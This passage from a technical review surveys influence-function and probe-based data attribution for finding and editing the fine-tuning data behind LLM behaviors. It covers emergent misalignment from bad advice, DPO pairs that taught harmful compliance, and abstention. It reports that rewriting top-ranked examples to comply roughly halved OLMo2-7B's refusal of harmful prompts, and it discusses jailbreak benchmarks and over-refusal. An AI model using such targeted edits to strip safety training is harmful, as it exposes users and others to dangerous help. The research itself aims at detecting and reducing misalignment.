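The direction can come from a probe or from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into separate features. This score takes as much computation as an ordinary influence function, so Kowal and colleagues simplify it in stages. They first replace the inverse curvature with the identity. By the chain rule, what remains is

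$$-v^{\top} M\, \nabla_{a_\ell} L(z,\theta),$$

where the matrix $M$ describes how changes to the parameters affect the activations for the query and the training example together. They replace $M$ with the identity too, which leaves only the direction $v$ and the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation. That gradient indicates how the activation would have to change for the model to produce the training response. The final step approximates this change by the difference between the activations for the training response $y$ and for the model's own response $y'$ to the same prompt $x$:

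$$v^{\top}\big(a_\ell(x,y) - a_\ell(x,y')\big).$$

This score is the projection difference, which earlier work on persona vectors used. Leaving out the model's own response gives the vector filter, $v^{\top}a_\ell(x,y)$, which amounts to scoring examples with a probe.

Kowal and colleagues call the projection difference and the vector filter first-order approximations of their method. The derivation usefully connects probes with influence functions, but the connection is loose because $M$ is not guaranteed to be close to the identity. Both approximations are much faster. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with the full method, 142 with the projection difference and 57 with the vector filter.

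They tested the scores on four datasets, each half benign and half misaligned. The misaligned half contained objectionable opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice or mistaken solutions to school math problems. After fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, they retrained it without the most or least influential examples, and an LLM judge rated how "evil" its answers were. Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially lowered the rating in every case. Concept Influence did best on all four datasets, and the simplified scores often matched ordinary influence functions. As in the risky-finance control, these conditions favor the scores, because half of each dataset is bad and the bad examples are obviously similar.

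*Concept Influence* also covers a real post-training dataset. A model trained on only the 5% of the data that the vector filter scored as safest matched the capability of a model trained on all of it, and had a much lower "evil" score. Some of that reduction presumably came from using less data, since the score rose with the amount of training data.

### Preference pairs that reward compliance

In *In-the-Wild Model Organisms*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) studied a behavior that nobody had deliberately trained into the model. They compared OLMo 2 7B before and after DPO, a form of preference training that uses pairs of accepted and rejected responses. After DPO, the model complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused, but only when they came with an instruction about form, such as a 50-word limit.

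The method, described further in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, represents both the behavior and the training data as differences between activations. Grok 4 wrote harmful requests with such instructions, and Xiao and Aranguri kept 150 that the model refused before preference training and answered afterward. For each request, they subtracted the activation for the refusal from the activation for the harmful answer, and averaged the differences. For each training pair, they subtracted the activation for the rejected response from the activation for the accepted one. A pair's score is the cosine between its difference and that average.

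Goodfire's score gives a cleaner comparison than Rosser and Lee's adaptation of it. It compares two responses within one model, so whatever the responses have in common cancels out. Rosser and Lee worked with ordinary fine-tuning data, which have no rejected response, so they had to compare two models on the same response.

The cause was clear from the top-ranked pairs. In each of the first five, the accepted response complied with an explicit or demeaning request and the rejected one refused. In the five lowest-ranked pairs, the reverse was true. Xiao and Aranguri deleted the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs, about 8%, and repeated the preference training. On 120 real user prompts of the same form, the rate of harmful responses fell by 63%. Choosing pairs with an LLM judge or a version of LESS produced a smaller reduction, although both methods did better than Xiao and Aranguri's ranking at the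 smallest deletion size tested. The retrained model did no worse on tests of mathematics, instruction following and excessive refusal.

| Method | Cost of scoring the full set |
|---|---|
| Goodfire's probe | about $30 |
| Adapted LESS | about $320 |
| LLM judge | about $500 |

Twenty language models wrote the responses, and removing the data from the four that contributed most to the problem reduced the behavior by 84%. This probably deletes far more than 30,000 pairs, so the result isn't fairly comparable with the probe's, but the method may be simpler for a developer who knows where the data came from.

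Refusal was also the one behavior that Rosser and Lee could filter, which is probably no coincidence. In both studies, training changed the model's behavior, and particular examples explicitly taught the change. Goodfire also searched for the cause among pairs of opposing responses, which are easier to rank than ordinary answers that resemble one another.

### Unequal effects of bad advice

Emergent misalignment allows a finer test because researchers can ask which harmful examples matter most. Jaburi and colleagues tried this in 2025 on a model trained on bad medical advice, in a conference paper they later withdrew. According to Epifano, they found that deleting the examples with the highest influence scores reduced misalignment about as much as deleting the examples a safety classifier flagged. Plain gradient similarity worked as well as EK-FAC.

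*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* continues that project with a proxy that contrasts good and bad answers. The fine-tuned model answers each of 44 questions ten times, and an LLM judge rates every answer. If $m_c$ is how misaligned answer $c$ is and $\bar m_q$ the average for question $q$, the proxy is in effect

$$f(\theta) = \sum_q \sum_{c} (m_c - \bar m_q)\,\log p_\theta(c \mid q).$$

An answer worse than the average for its question counts positively and a better one negatively, so features that all the answers share, such as fluent English or the style of giving advice, largely cancel out. IF-Guide subtracted non-toxic completions for the same reason.

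The main experiments used 5,900 examples of bad career advice and OLMo 3 7B after supervised fine-tuning. Each setting had 12 training runs with different starting values and data orders.

| Examples deleted | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |
| 20% most harmful by WildGuard | little change |
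| 20% least harmful by WildGuard | about 47% |

Deleting examples from either end of the ranking had the predicted effect. The increase in misalignment after deleting the least influential examples is especially useful evidence, because removing harmful data does not normally make a model worse. In a further test, models trained on separate tenths of the data became less misaligned as the influence scores fell, though not at every step. The misalignment rate was about 20 points higher with the top tenth than with a random tenth, and about 20 points lower with the bottom tenth. Influence scores therefore reached the third grade of success here, in which larger scores go with larger effects.

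Part of the difference arises because examples with little influence on broad misalignment also tend to have less effect on the narrow task. Models trained on the least influential fifth of the data gave bad advice on the original topic slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for models trained on the full dataset.

Labeling accuracy again predicted the effect of deletion poorly. In a mixture of good and bad advice, WildGuard distinguished the two almost perfectly, scoring 0.9998 on a scale where chance is 0.5, compared with 0.9171 for EK-FAC. But deleting data by EK-FAC score changed the misalignment rate at least as much as deleting it by WildGuard score. In the risky-finance control, by contrast, EK-FAC did worse than its detection rate suggested. The contrastive proxy may be one reason for the difference, and the newer result is more reliable because it used 12 runs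 per setting.

These scores also depended on the model. Scores from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for automotive advice and sometimes negative for career and educational advice. When the researchers retrained OLMo, deleting data by its own scores generally worked best, but in the experiments on target skills, data chosen with another model's scores was often just as good. Perhaps the same examples teach a skill to many models, while the bad advice that most changes a model's character varies from model to model.

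Deleting the most influential fifth lowered misalignment by about 5 points, and measuring this took more than 5,000 answers per setting. Rosser and Lee's July study used 100 questions per behavior, so it would probably have missed an effect that small. Its results rule out a large advantage over random deletion for most of the behaviors, but not a modest one.

### Deleting half of the known bad examples

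In September 2026, Epifano responded to the July study with an experiment that did not require searching for bad data. He fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,849 examples of bad medical advice and an equal number of ordinary chats. He then deleted a random 10%, 25% or 50% of the bad examples, so he knew every deleted example was harmful. He kept the number of training steps the same and trained three models for each setting.

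| Bad examples deleted | Share of the whole dataset | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28.5% |
| 10% | 5% | 28.4% |
| 25% | 12.5% | 26.8% |
| 50% | 25% | 26.3% |

Deleting half of the bad examples uses the same 25% deletion budget that Rosser and Lee had in their second round. Even with a perfect detector, it lowered misalignment by only 2.2 points. Deleting a quarter of the bad examples also had little effect on Gemma 4 12B, and with risky financial advice the reduction was 4 points and statistically uncertain. The remaining examples seem to be enough to teach the behavior. Consistent with this, *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* found that training on only 5% of its career advice, about 300 examples, produced roughly the full rate of misalignment.

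Epifano had only three runs per setting and trained a very small adapter on a single layer, so deletion could have a somewhat larger effect than he measured. For the 25% deletion, the 95% interval runs from a fall of 5.4 points to a rise of 2.0. He also chose among the bad examples at random, while good influence scores could identify the ones that matter most. Even so, his results change how to read the risky-finance control, which showed that the judge and the probe could find bad data and that misalignment disappears when almost all of it is gone. If a broad assistant behavior has as many interchangeable sources as this one, deleting a tenth or a quarter of the data would leave it largely intact, even with a perfect ranking.

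## Deleting, upweighting or rewriting the same examples

When deleting examples by influence score does no better than deleting them at random, as in most of Rosser and Lee's July 2026 experiments, the scores may have picked the wrong examples, or deletion may be too weak to change the model even when the examples are right. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions did poorly in most of their tests, and concluded that researchers need other ways to find influential examples. That conclusion depends on the first explanation. Google DeepMind's experiment on confusion about dates fits the second, because replacing responses worked where deleting the prompts had not.

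In September 2026, Luo and colleagues kept the influence ranking fixed and varied the intervention. They deleted the selected examples, doubled their weight, or kept their prompts and replaced the responses. If replacing responses works much better on the selected examples than on random ones, the ranking contains useful information that deletion did not reveal.

### One ranking, several interventions

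Their main target was abstention on unanswerable questions. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models on such questions and found that larger models were hardly better at abstaining, and that fine-tuning for reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average.

Most of the 300 abstention queries that Luo and colleagues used for scoring are questions whose answer nobody knows or questions that rest on a false premise. A language model wrote the target answers, each a short sentence that expresses uncertainty without mentioning the topic. The proxy therefore depends on how readily the model being studied declines in general terms.

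The researchers fine-tuned four open models (OLMo2-1B, Qwen3.5-2B, Gemma3-4B and OLMo2-7B) on 64,000 examples from the Tulu 3 data and computed influence scores for each model with EK-FAC. They selected the 1,600 highest-scoring and the 1,600 lowest-scoring examples, each 2.5% of the data. Every intervention started from the same base model and kept the same data order. For comparison, they applied the same interventions to random sets of 1,600 examples.

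The researchers rewrote responses by replacing each one with a stock sentence. To strengthen abstention, they used one of 80 sentences declining to answer. To weaken it, they used one of 20 sentences offering help, such as "Absolutely, I am fully ready to comply with your request." These 20 sentences contain no answer, so a model could learn to agree without learning to answer.

The evaluation used 1,800 prompts from AbstentionBench, and another language model judged whether each answer was an abstention. The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions that the models declined to answer.

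### Doubled weight and deletion

If the scores are right, upweighting top-ranked examples or deleting bottom-ranked ones should strengthen abstention, and doing the reverse should weaken it. Luo and colleagues found neither pattern. The effects were unstable during training and did not reliably exceed those of random interventions. In some cases, abstention increased after the researchers deleted top-ranked examples or upweighted bottom-ranked ones, the opposite of what the scores predicted.

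Raising the weight did not steadily increase the effect, and neither did repeating the experiment with 800 and 3,200 examples. Reweighting therefore failed the tests of direction and dose, and showed little sign of beating random selection, the weakest grade of success.

The reversals may be noise. Recall on one kind of question is calculated from at most a few hundred prompts, and the researchers smoothed the curves to reduce the variation between checkpoints. The results are better evidence that reweighting had little effect than that it had the opposite of the predicted effect.

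Reweighting sometimes works as predicted. Chen and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, made induction heads form later by deleting high-scoring pretraining examples and sooner by repeating them. They changed up to 10% of the examples from the period when the head forms, and the highest-scoring 10% accounted for up to half of the total positive influence. The abstention experiment made a smaller change, to 2.5% of a fine-tuning set, and its target was much broader than a single attention head.

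### Rewriting the responses

Luo and colleagues found much larger effects when they rewrote the responses of the same examples. The table gives recall, in percent, after they replaced 1,600 responses with abstentions.

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Top-ranked rewritten | Bottom-ranked rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
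| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

Rewriting selected examples beat rewriting random ones in all eight comparisons, by between 2 and 16 points. Rewriting the selected examples' responses to comply lowered recall more than making the same change to random examples. Here too, the effect generally grew as the researchers rewrote more examples, from 800 to 1,600 to 3,200.

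Part of the gain comes from the model declining more questions of every kind. For OLMo2-7B, rewriting the bottom-ranked examples raised recall by 16 points, but accuracy stayed at 70%, so the extra correct abstentions were offset by about as many new mistakes on questions the model should have answered. A rough calculation from the reported averages suggests that the model declined about 11% of answerable questions before the rewriting and 24% afterward.

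Luo and colleagues argue that the change was still targeted. Recall rose most on the two kinds of question in the query set and less on subjective questions and those with missing context, while rewriting random examples had a more even effect. The change was therefore somewhat selective among unanswerable questions, but that doesn't make up for the worse results on answerable ones. General ability suffered little by comparison. OLMo2-1B lost 2 to 3 points on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, but about as much when the researchers rewrote random examples.

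### Refusing harmful requests

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment on OLMo2-7B with refusal of harmful requests as the target. They computed scores from 300 harmful prompts and used new stock refusals. They looked at an early stage of fine-tuning, when the model's safety was still improving, because the Tulu 3 data already include safety examples.

The first three score columns show the share of harmful prompts that the model refused. HarmBench is a general collection of such prompts, WildJailbreak contains prompts disguised to get past a model's safety training, and TrustLLM covers 13 kinds of jailbreak. On XSTest, a lower score should mean more needless refusals.

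| Intervention | Examples | HarmBench | WildJailbreak, harmful | TrustLLM | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.841 | 0.792 | 0.763 | 0.516 |
| Rewritten to refuse | Top-ranked | 0.859 | 0.880 | 0.803 | 0.252 |
| Rewritten to refuse | Bottom-ranked | 0.838 | 0.831 | 0.775 | 0.368 |
| Rewritten to refuse | Random | 0.844 | 0.795 | 0.758 | 0.504 |
| Rewritten to comply | Top-ranked | 0.416 | 0.334 | 0.445 | 0.252 |
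| Rewritten to comply | Bottom-ranked | 0.584 | 0.471 | 0.488 | 0.420 |
| Rewritten to comply | Random | 0.631 | 0.346 | 0.573 | 0.444 |
| Weight doubled | Top-ranked | 0.816 | 0.779 | 0.753 | 0.536 |
| Weight doubled | Bottom-ranked | 0.863 | 0.784 | 0.763 | 0.544 |
| Weight doubled | Random | 0.853 | 0.793 | 0.750 | 0.524 |
| Deleted | Top-ranked | 0.825 | 0.784 | 0.738 | 0.472 |
| Deleted | Bottom-ranked | 0.825 | 0.784 | 0.773 | 0.516 |
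| Deleted | Random | 0.806 | 0.763 | 0.728 | 0.600 |

On HarmBench, deleting the examples at either end of the ranking gave a refusal rate of 0.825, although the scores predict that the two deletions change it in opposite directions. Doubling the examples' weights moved the refusal rate in the opposite direction from the prediction at both ends, but only by 2 or 3 percentage points. The HarmBench figures are consistent with 320 prompts, and at that sample size two rates near 0.84 must differ by almost 6 points to be significant at the usual 95% level. The effects of changing the weights are therefore too small to distinguish from sampling noise.

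Rewriting the top-ranked examples to comply cut refusal on HarmBench from 0.841 to 0.416. Rewriting random examples the same way cut it to 0.631, so choosing examples by rank roughly doubled the drop. The difference is far too large to be sampling noise, though the comparison appears to use only one random set.

Top-ranked examples did not have this advantage over random ones on other tests. On WildJailbreak's harmful prompts, the refusal rate was 0.334 with top-ranked examples and 0.346 with random ones. On Do-Anything-Now, another set of jailbreak prompts, random examples reduced refusal slightly more, to 0.520 compared with 0.567 for top-ranked ones. On these tests, any 1,600 compliant responses seem to cause most of the drop in refusal.

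The drop in refusals may also overstate how much harmful help the models gave. According to Ai2's report on a later model, *Olmo 3* (2025), several of these tests use a classifier to decide whether a response refuses or complies, so a model that copied the stock sentence and gave no dangerous information could count as complying. Still, some of the change went beyond empty agreement. On ToxiGen, where another classifier looks for hate speech in the model's text, the safety score fell from 0.958 to 0.787 with the top-ranked examples and to 0.936 with random ones.

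Rewriting the top-ranked examples as refusals halved the XSTest score, from 0.516 to 0.252, while adding less than 2 points on HarmBench and 9 on WildJailbreak. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes XSTest as 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that resemble them, and the scores in the table are consistent with testing only the safe ones. Luo and colleagues attribute the drop to over-refusal, perhaps because their queries covered harmful requests so broadly.

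But over-refusal cannot explain why rewriting the same examples to comply gave the same score of 0.252. The scores on WildJailbreak's harmless prompts are also puzzling. They rose from 0.644 to 0.764 when the top-ranked examples taught refusal, and fell to 0.288 when they taught compliance. A higher score should mean fewer refusals on these prompts, but the scores changed as if they measured how often the model refused. It is therefore hard to tell from these results how much worse the model handles harmless requests, though the effect probably isn't small.

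### What rewriting does to the forecast

The influence score predicts the effect of giving the existing response more or less weight. A rewritten response has a different gradient, so training on it moves the parameters in a different direction. Successful rewriting therefore does not confirm the score's prediction.

Kong, Shen and Huang (2022), in *Resolving Training Biases via Influence-based Data Relabeling*, used the appropriate forecast for classifiers. In the notation of the first section, replacing the response $y$ to a prompt $x$ with $\tilde y$ gives

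$$\Delta f \approx \frac{1}{N}\big[I_f(x,\tilde y) - I_f(x,y)\big].$$

Deletion contributes only the second term. Rewriting also adds the first, which can be much larger.

In the pool of ten numbers, with eight 0s and two 5s, deleting a 0 should raise the mean by 0.1. If we instead replace the 0 with a 20, the forecast change is $(19+1)/10 = 2$, because a 20 has a score of 19 and a 0 has a score of −1. The true change is also 2, because the pool still has ten numbers. This is twenty times the forecast for deletion, and nearly all of it comes from the 20, whose effect the 0's score doesn't measure.

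For a classifier with two labels, the old score is much more informative, because changing the label exactly reverses the direction of the gradient. Kong and colleagues show that if the model gives the current label probability $p$, the predicted effect of changing it is $1/(1-p)$ times the effect of deleting the example, which is twice as large at $p = 0.5$ and ten times as large at $p = 0.9$. They prove, within the same linear approximation, that relabeling harmful examples lowers the test loss more than discarding them does. In *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, Yang, Xu and Yu (2023) found that changing fewer than 2% of the training labels could flip a prediction in simple two-class models.

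A stock abstention response needs its own score because it isn't the exact opposite of the response it replaces; a language model can respond to a prompt in countless ways. Luo and colleagues calculated these scores using the model trained on the original data, keeping the query gradient and curvature fixed. Scores rose in every group, and rose most for the bottom-ranked examples, which went from negative to positive. A second method, which measures how the losses on an example and on the queries vary together under small random changes to the parameters, also favored the new responses throughout training.

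This confirms that the new responses push in the intended direction, as expected, since they closely resemble the target answers. Rewriting top-ranked examples also produced a larger gain than rewriting random ones in all four models. If an abstention had the same score on every prompt, the formula would predict the largest gain from rewriting bottom-ranked examples, a smaller one from random examples and the smallest from top-ranked ones. Under the linear forecast, the same kind of abstention must therefore have had a larger effect when paired with top-ranked prompts than with random ones.

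The ranking therefore helps show where a new response will have the most effect, even though it did not predict the effect of reweighting the old one. The formula suggests that ranking by the difference between the new and old scores would work better for this purpose, but Luo and colleagues did not include that ranking in their comparison of selection methods.

### Influence or topic

A simpler explanation is that the scores just find prompts related to unanswerable questions. Teaching a model to abstain on such prompts would have more effect than teaching it to abstain on random requests for code or recipes, and a developer could find the related prompts without influence functions.

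Luo and colleagues tested this with a probe trained on separate data to distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions. Examples from both ends of the influence ranking scored higher on the probe than the training data as a whole, so the influence scores partly reflect topic. But these were not the highest-scoring examples on the probe.

Luo and colleagues then rewrote the examples that the probe ranked highest. Rewriting the responses to comply had an effect comparable to that of influence-based selection, but rewriting them to abstain produced little gain. They suggest that many of these examples already had responses that abstained, so the rewrites taught the model little new.

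If that is right, the comparison does not fully rule out the topic explanation. A fairer control would use the probe to find prompts about unanswerable questions, keep those whose responses gave an answer, and rewrite only these. A keyword search or an LLM judge could also find such prompts, but the comparison included neither.

A wider comparison, run only on OLMo2-1B, gives better evidence for influence functions. It included gradient similarity, TRAK, and each example's gradient size and loss. When the new responses abstained, influence functions had the largest effect late in training, while most of the other methods stayed much closer to random selection. Gradient similarity should also find prompts on the right topic, so its weaker results suggest that matching the topic isn't enough and that including the curvature helps. When the new responses complied, the probe was ahead early in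 training, but influence functions had the largest effect by the end.

Selecting examples by the absolute size of their scores worked nearly as well as using the signed scores, although the sign is essential for deletion.

Comparing rankings between models also suggests that the size of a score is more stable than its sign. OLMo2-1B and OLMo2-7B shared 41.5% of their top-ranked examples and 49.5% of their bottom-ranked ones, compared with 2.5% expected by chance. But between 12.5% and 15.2% of Gemma3-4B's bottom-ranked examples were among the top-ranked examples of each other model. These examples apparently matter to abstention in both models, but their scores have opposite signs. Using OLMo2-1B's rankings to choose which examples to rewrite for the other three models still usually worked better than choosing at random.

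To rewrite training examples, a developer must know what the new responses should be. Luo and colleagues say their method best suits behaviors with clear responses for and against, such as abstention and refusal. A developer couldn't use a stock sentence to teach a model to stop giving both sides of every political dispute, because each response would have to address the question in its prompt. An obvious edit can also fail to remove the cause of a habit, as Rosser and Lee found when they removed the bold markers from their training responses.

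## Why predicted and measured changes differ

Influence scores can mispredict the result of retraining for several unrelated reasons. The effects of training examples overlap, and the influence formula describes a different procedure from the one a developer carries out. Two training runs on the same data can also give different results, the proxy used to measure a behavior may not track it, and the data that causes the behavior may not look like the cause. Each problem needs its own remedy, so it helps to know which one applies.

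### Scores for one example, deletions of thousands

Koh and Liang removed one training image at a time and left open how well the scores predict the effect of removing a whole group. Koh, Ang and colleagues studied this using logistic regression in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019). The loss in logistic regression has a single minimum, so the main possible source of error in the predictions is the size of the deletion.

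"On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects" tests how well influence scores predict the effect of removing many training examples at once. On each of five datasets, including hospital records, spam and handwritten digits, the researchers built 1,700 groups that held between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. They tried to make the predictions fail by choosing groups whose members should affect the model in similar ways, such as examples with similar features, similar gradients or large scores for the same test example. They then retrained the model without each group. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99, much higher than they had expected.

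The sizes were less accurate. The forecasts usually had the right sign but were too small, except for groups whose removal lowered the test loss. To see why, let $g_S$ be the sum of the group's gradients and $H$ the curvature of the total loss. The influence function predicts that deleting the group moves the parameters by

$$H^{-1} g_S.$$

But the deleted examples also supplied part of the curvature, and without them less holds the parameters in place. If $H_S$ is the group's share, a better estimate is

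$$(H - H_S)^{-1} g_S.$$

Correcting the forecast for the curvature that a deleted group removes is a single step of Newton's method, and it came very close to the true effect in most of the experiments. In the pool of ten numbers, deleting both 5s removed a fifth of the curvature, so the uncorrected forecast of −0.8 was four-fifths of the true change. The correction needs a new matrix inverse for every group, so it is far slower to compute than a sum of scores. When a developer adds a group instead of deleting it, the uncorrected forecast is usually too large rather than too small.

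Koh and colleagues also built artificial datasets in which the predicted and actual effects had opposite signs. The theory therefore doesn't guarantee that the high correlations they found on real datasets will hold on others. The researchers left neural networks as an open question.

A developer usually wants more than a forecast for a given group, namely the group whose deletion would change the behavior most. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, prove that ranking examples by score can miss that group even in linear regression. One reason is leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the fitted value at a point depends on the point itself. If a point has score $v$ and leverage $h$, deleting it changes the target by

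$$\frac{v}{1-h}.$$

One point might have a score of 10 and a leverage of 0.1, and another a score of 8 and a leverage of 0.5. Their true effects are 11.1 and 16, respectively, so ranking them by score puts them in the wrong order.

Correcting every score for leverage still doesn't solve the problem, because points interact. Hu and colleagues call one kind of interaction amplification. If the data contain $c$ identical copies of a point, deleting all of them has

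$$\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

times the effect of deleting one. With two copies and a leverage of 0.4, the ratio is 6. As long as one copy remains it keeps the model roughly where it was, so each copy looks unimportant when scored alone. The opposite case is cancellation, in which deleting either of two points raises the target, but deleting both raises it less than deleting only the more influential one. Once the first point is gone the fit has changed, and deleting the second pushes the target back down.

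The remedy they study is to delete the top example, refit the model, compute new scores and repeat. This beat a single ranking at every group size they tried, on a regression dataset, a classification dataset and a small neural network for handwritten digits. It handles cancellation well, but it can't undo a bad first choice, and it can fail under amplification because it also scores one copy at a time. It is also slow. Rosser and Lee deleted about 2,500 examples in their first round, so rescoring after each deletion would have taken about 2,500 fine-tuning runs per behavior. A developer could instead rescore after every few hundred deletions, which should account for some of the interactions.

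Overlap between examples is just as harmful when the scores choose which data to keep. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) selected between 500 and 5,000 images from two image datasets and trained a small network from scratch on each selection. Ordinary influence scores did worse than random selection because the chosen images omitted entire classes. A correction to the scores helped, but they still did worse than random selection at most selection sizes. The paper proposes a term for interactions between the chosen examples.

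### When any few examples would be enough

Redundancy can make the additive forecast much worse than it was in logistic regression. Suppose a pool contains $m$ examples that support a behavior, and each additional one wins over a tenth of the prompts on which the model doesn't yet show it. The model then shows the behavior at a rate of

$$1 - 0.9^m.$$

With 50 supporting examples, the rate is 99.5%, and the last example added only 0.057 percentage points. The examples are interchangeable, so each gets that score. The additive forecast for deleting several examples is that score times the number deleted.

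| Supporting examples deleted, out of 50 | Forecast fall in the rate | True fall |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| 25 | 0.014 | 0.067 |
| 40 | 0.023 | 0.344 |
| 50 | 0.029 | 0.995 |

The forecast is reasonable for removing five examples, but for removing all 50 it predicts a fall of about 3 percentage points, when the behavior would in fact disappear. Scores computed at an earlier stage of learning would not help, because no single slope fits the whole curve. With five supporting examples, the sixth adds 0.059 to the rate. Multiplying that by 50 predicts a fall of almost 3, which is impossible because a rate cannot fall by more than 1.

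Redundancy also makes the ranking less reliable. The responsible examples score only 0.00057 each, so modest errors in estimating these scores could put unrelated examples above them.

In a larger pool, even a good ranking can look useless. If 500 examples support the behavior and deleting by rank removes 400 of them, the remaining 100 still produce a rate above 99.9%. Deleting a random tenth of the pool would leave about 450 supporting examples and the same rate. An evaluation would find no difference between the two deletions, so a researcher might conclude that the scores contained no information.

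The curve is invented, but the experiments on emergent misalignment fit its general shape. Deleting half of the known bad examples barely helped, and a few hundred were enough to teach the behavior. A developer who suspects that examples are redundant can test this by deleting larger and larger shares of the suspected data. If the behavior barely changes until almost all of that data is gone, the small influence scores were correct for small deletions but misleading for large ones.

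### What the score estimates in a neural network

Influence functions often predict poorly how retraining will change a neural network, even when only one training example is removed. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) divided the difference between predicted and actual changes into five parts and measured them on tasks that included image classification and language modeling.

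The largest discrepancies come from three differences between the procedure the formula describes and actual retraining. The first is the starting point. The formula estimates how a trained model would move from its current parameters, whereas a developer retrains from the parameters the model had before training. In a network with many equally good solutions, the two procedures can reach different ones.

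A model with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, shows how retraining without an example can change a model even when the example's influence score is zero. Suppose one training example has the loss $\tfrac12(a+b-2)^2$ and another has the loss $\tfrac12(a-2)^2$. Training on both leads to $a=2$ and $b=0$, where both losses are zero. If we delete the second example and continue training from there, nothing changes, because the first example is still fitted perfectly. If we instead retrain from $a=b=0$, gradient descent goes to the nearest solution, $a=b=1$. The second example's gradient at the original trained parameters is zero, so its influence score for $b$ is zero, yet retraining without it raises $b$ from 0 to 1.

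Damping also causes a difference because it is equivalent to penalizing movement away from the current parameters, which ordinary retraining does not do. The remaining large difference arises because developers stop training before the model reaches a minimum. If they continued training without one example, much of the change would come from the extra training rather than from removing the example. Bae and colleagues regard that part of the change as a nuisance and argue that influence functions are more useful than retraining because they leave it out. Comparing two runs of equal length also largely avoids the problem.

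The other two parts are real calculation errors. One comes from approximating a curve with a straight line, and the other from inverting the curvature matrix only approximately. For most of the networks, these two errors were at least ten times smaller than the other parts. A more accurate curvature matrix would therefore have brought the scores only slightly closer to the results of retraining.

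Bae and colleagues identify what the scores do estimate, which they name the proximal Bregman response function. For deleting an example $z$ from a model with parameters $\theta^s$, it is the $\theta$ that minimizes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i(\theta,\theta^s) - \frac{1}{N}L(z,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2,$$

where $D_i$ measures how far the prediction on training example $i$ has moved from the one the trained model gave. The middle term pushes the model to do worse on $z$, while the other two keep its predictions and parameters close to what they were. In effect, the score estimates what would happen if the existing model gently unlearned one example. This is the local adjustment that Grosse and colleagues used to check their scores for large language models.

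Researchers usually want influence functions to predict how a model would change if it were retrained without certain examples. "If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?" concludes that they accurately estimate something else. That is a fair defense of using them to find mislabeled examples, but someone who plans to delete data and retrain needs to know the effect of retraining.

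### Differentiating through the whole run

A more direct solution is to calculate how the final model depends on each example's weight through every step of training. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, do this. Let $w$ list the weights of all training examples, and let $f(w)$ be the proxy after a complete training run with those weights. Ordinary training gives every example a weight of 1, and their forecast for any other weighting is

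$$\hat f(w) = f(\mathbf 1) + \nabla_w f(\mathbf 1)^{\top}(w - \mathbf 1).$$

Setting an example's weight to zero deletes it, so the predicted effect of deleting a group is again the sum of the predicted effects of deleting each example. MAGIC differs from earlier methods in how it computes the gradient. LESS ignores how an example changes the gradients at later steps, and the classical influence function assumes a unique minimum, while MAGIC applies the chain rule to the actual sequence of training updates. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), this takes about as much compute as training the model.

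Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC's forecasts by deleting random 1% subsets of the training data and retraining. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions, the rank correlation between predicted and actual test losses averaged 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. For an image classifier, it was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes well without rescaling, so it reached the most demanding grade of success, at least for small changes in loss.

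Like the methods it outperformed, MAGIC makes a linear approximation around the trained model and adds up the estimated effects of the deleted examples. This additive assumption can't explain why the other methods failed on these subsets. They must have estimated the individual effects badly, as the analysis by Bae and colleagues suggests.

However, the test favored linear forecasts, because removing a random 1% of the data changes a model much less than removing the top tenth of a ranking, where the examples are likely to resemble one another. Hu and colleagues raise a related objection to this type of evaluation. When a metric assumes that effects add up, methods that share the assumption may score well without being better at attribution. MAGIC would also fail on the two-parameter example. If training runs to convergence, $b$ ends at 0 for every positive weight on the second example, so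 the derivative is zero, and only removing the example entirely changes the result.

MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight should roughly double its effect. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth, but a developer can often modify them to make them smooth. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) does this and uses the resulting gradients to choose fine-tuning data for models with up to two billion parameters.

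The remaining obstacle is computation, because each gradient covers every possible deletion but only for one query or one averaged proxy. Explaining a thousand separate answers would take a thousand gradients. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* studies how to recover the gradients for many queries together. A developer who wants to remove one habit, and has one query set that represents it, may have enough compute for the single gradient needed.

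### Two runs on the same data

Ilyas and Engstrom got such close agreement partly by fixing the initial parameters and the order of the data, so that nothing varied except the deleted examples. Without those restrictions, no forecast based on the data could match every run. For a given dataset the expected squared error of a forecast $\hat f$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f),$$

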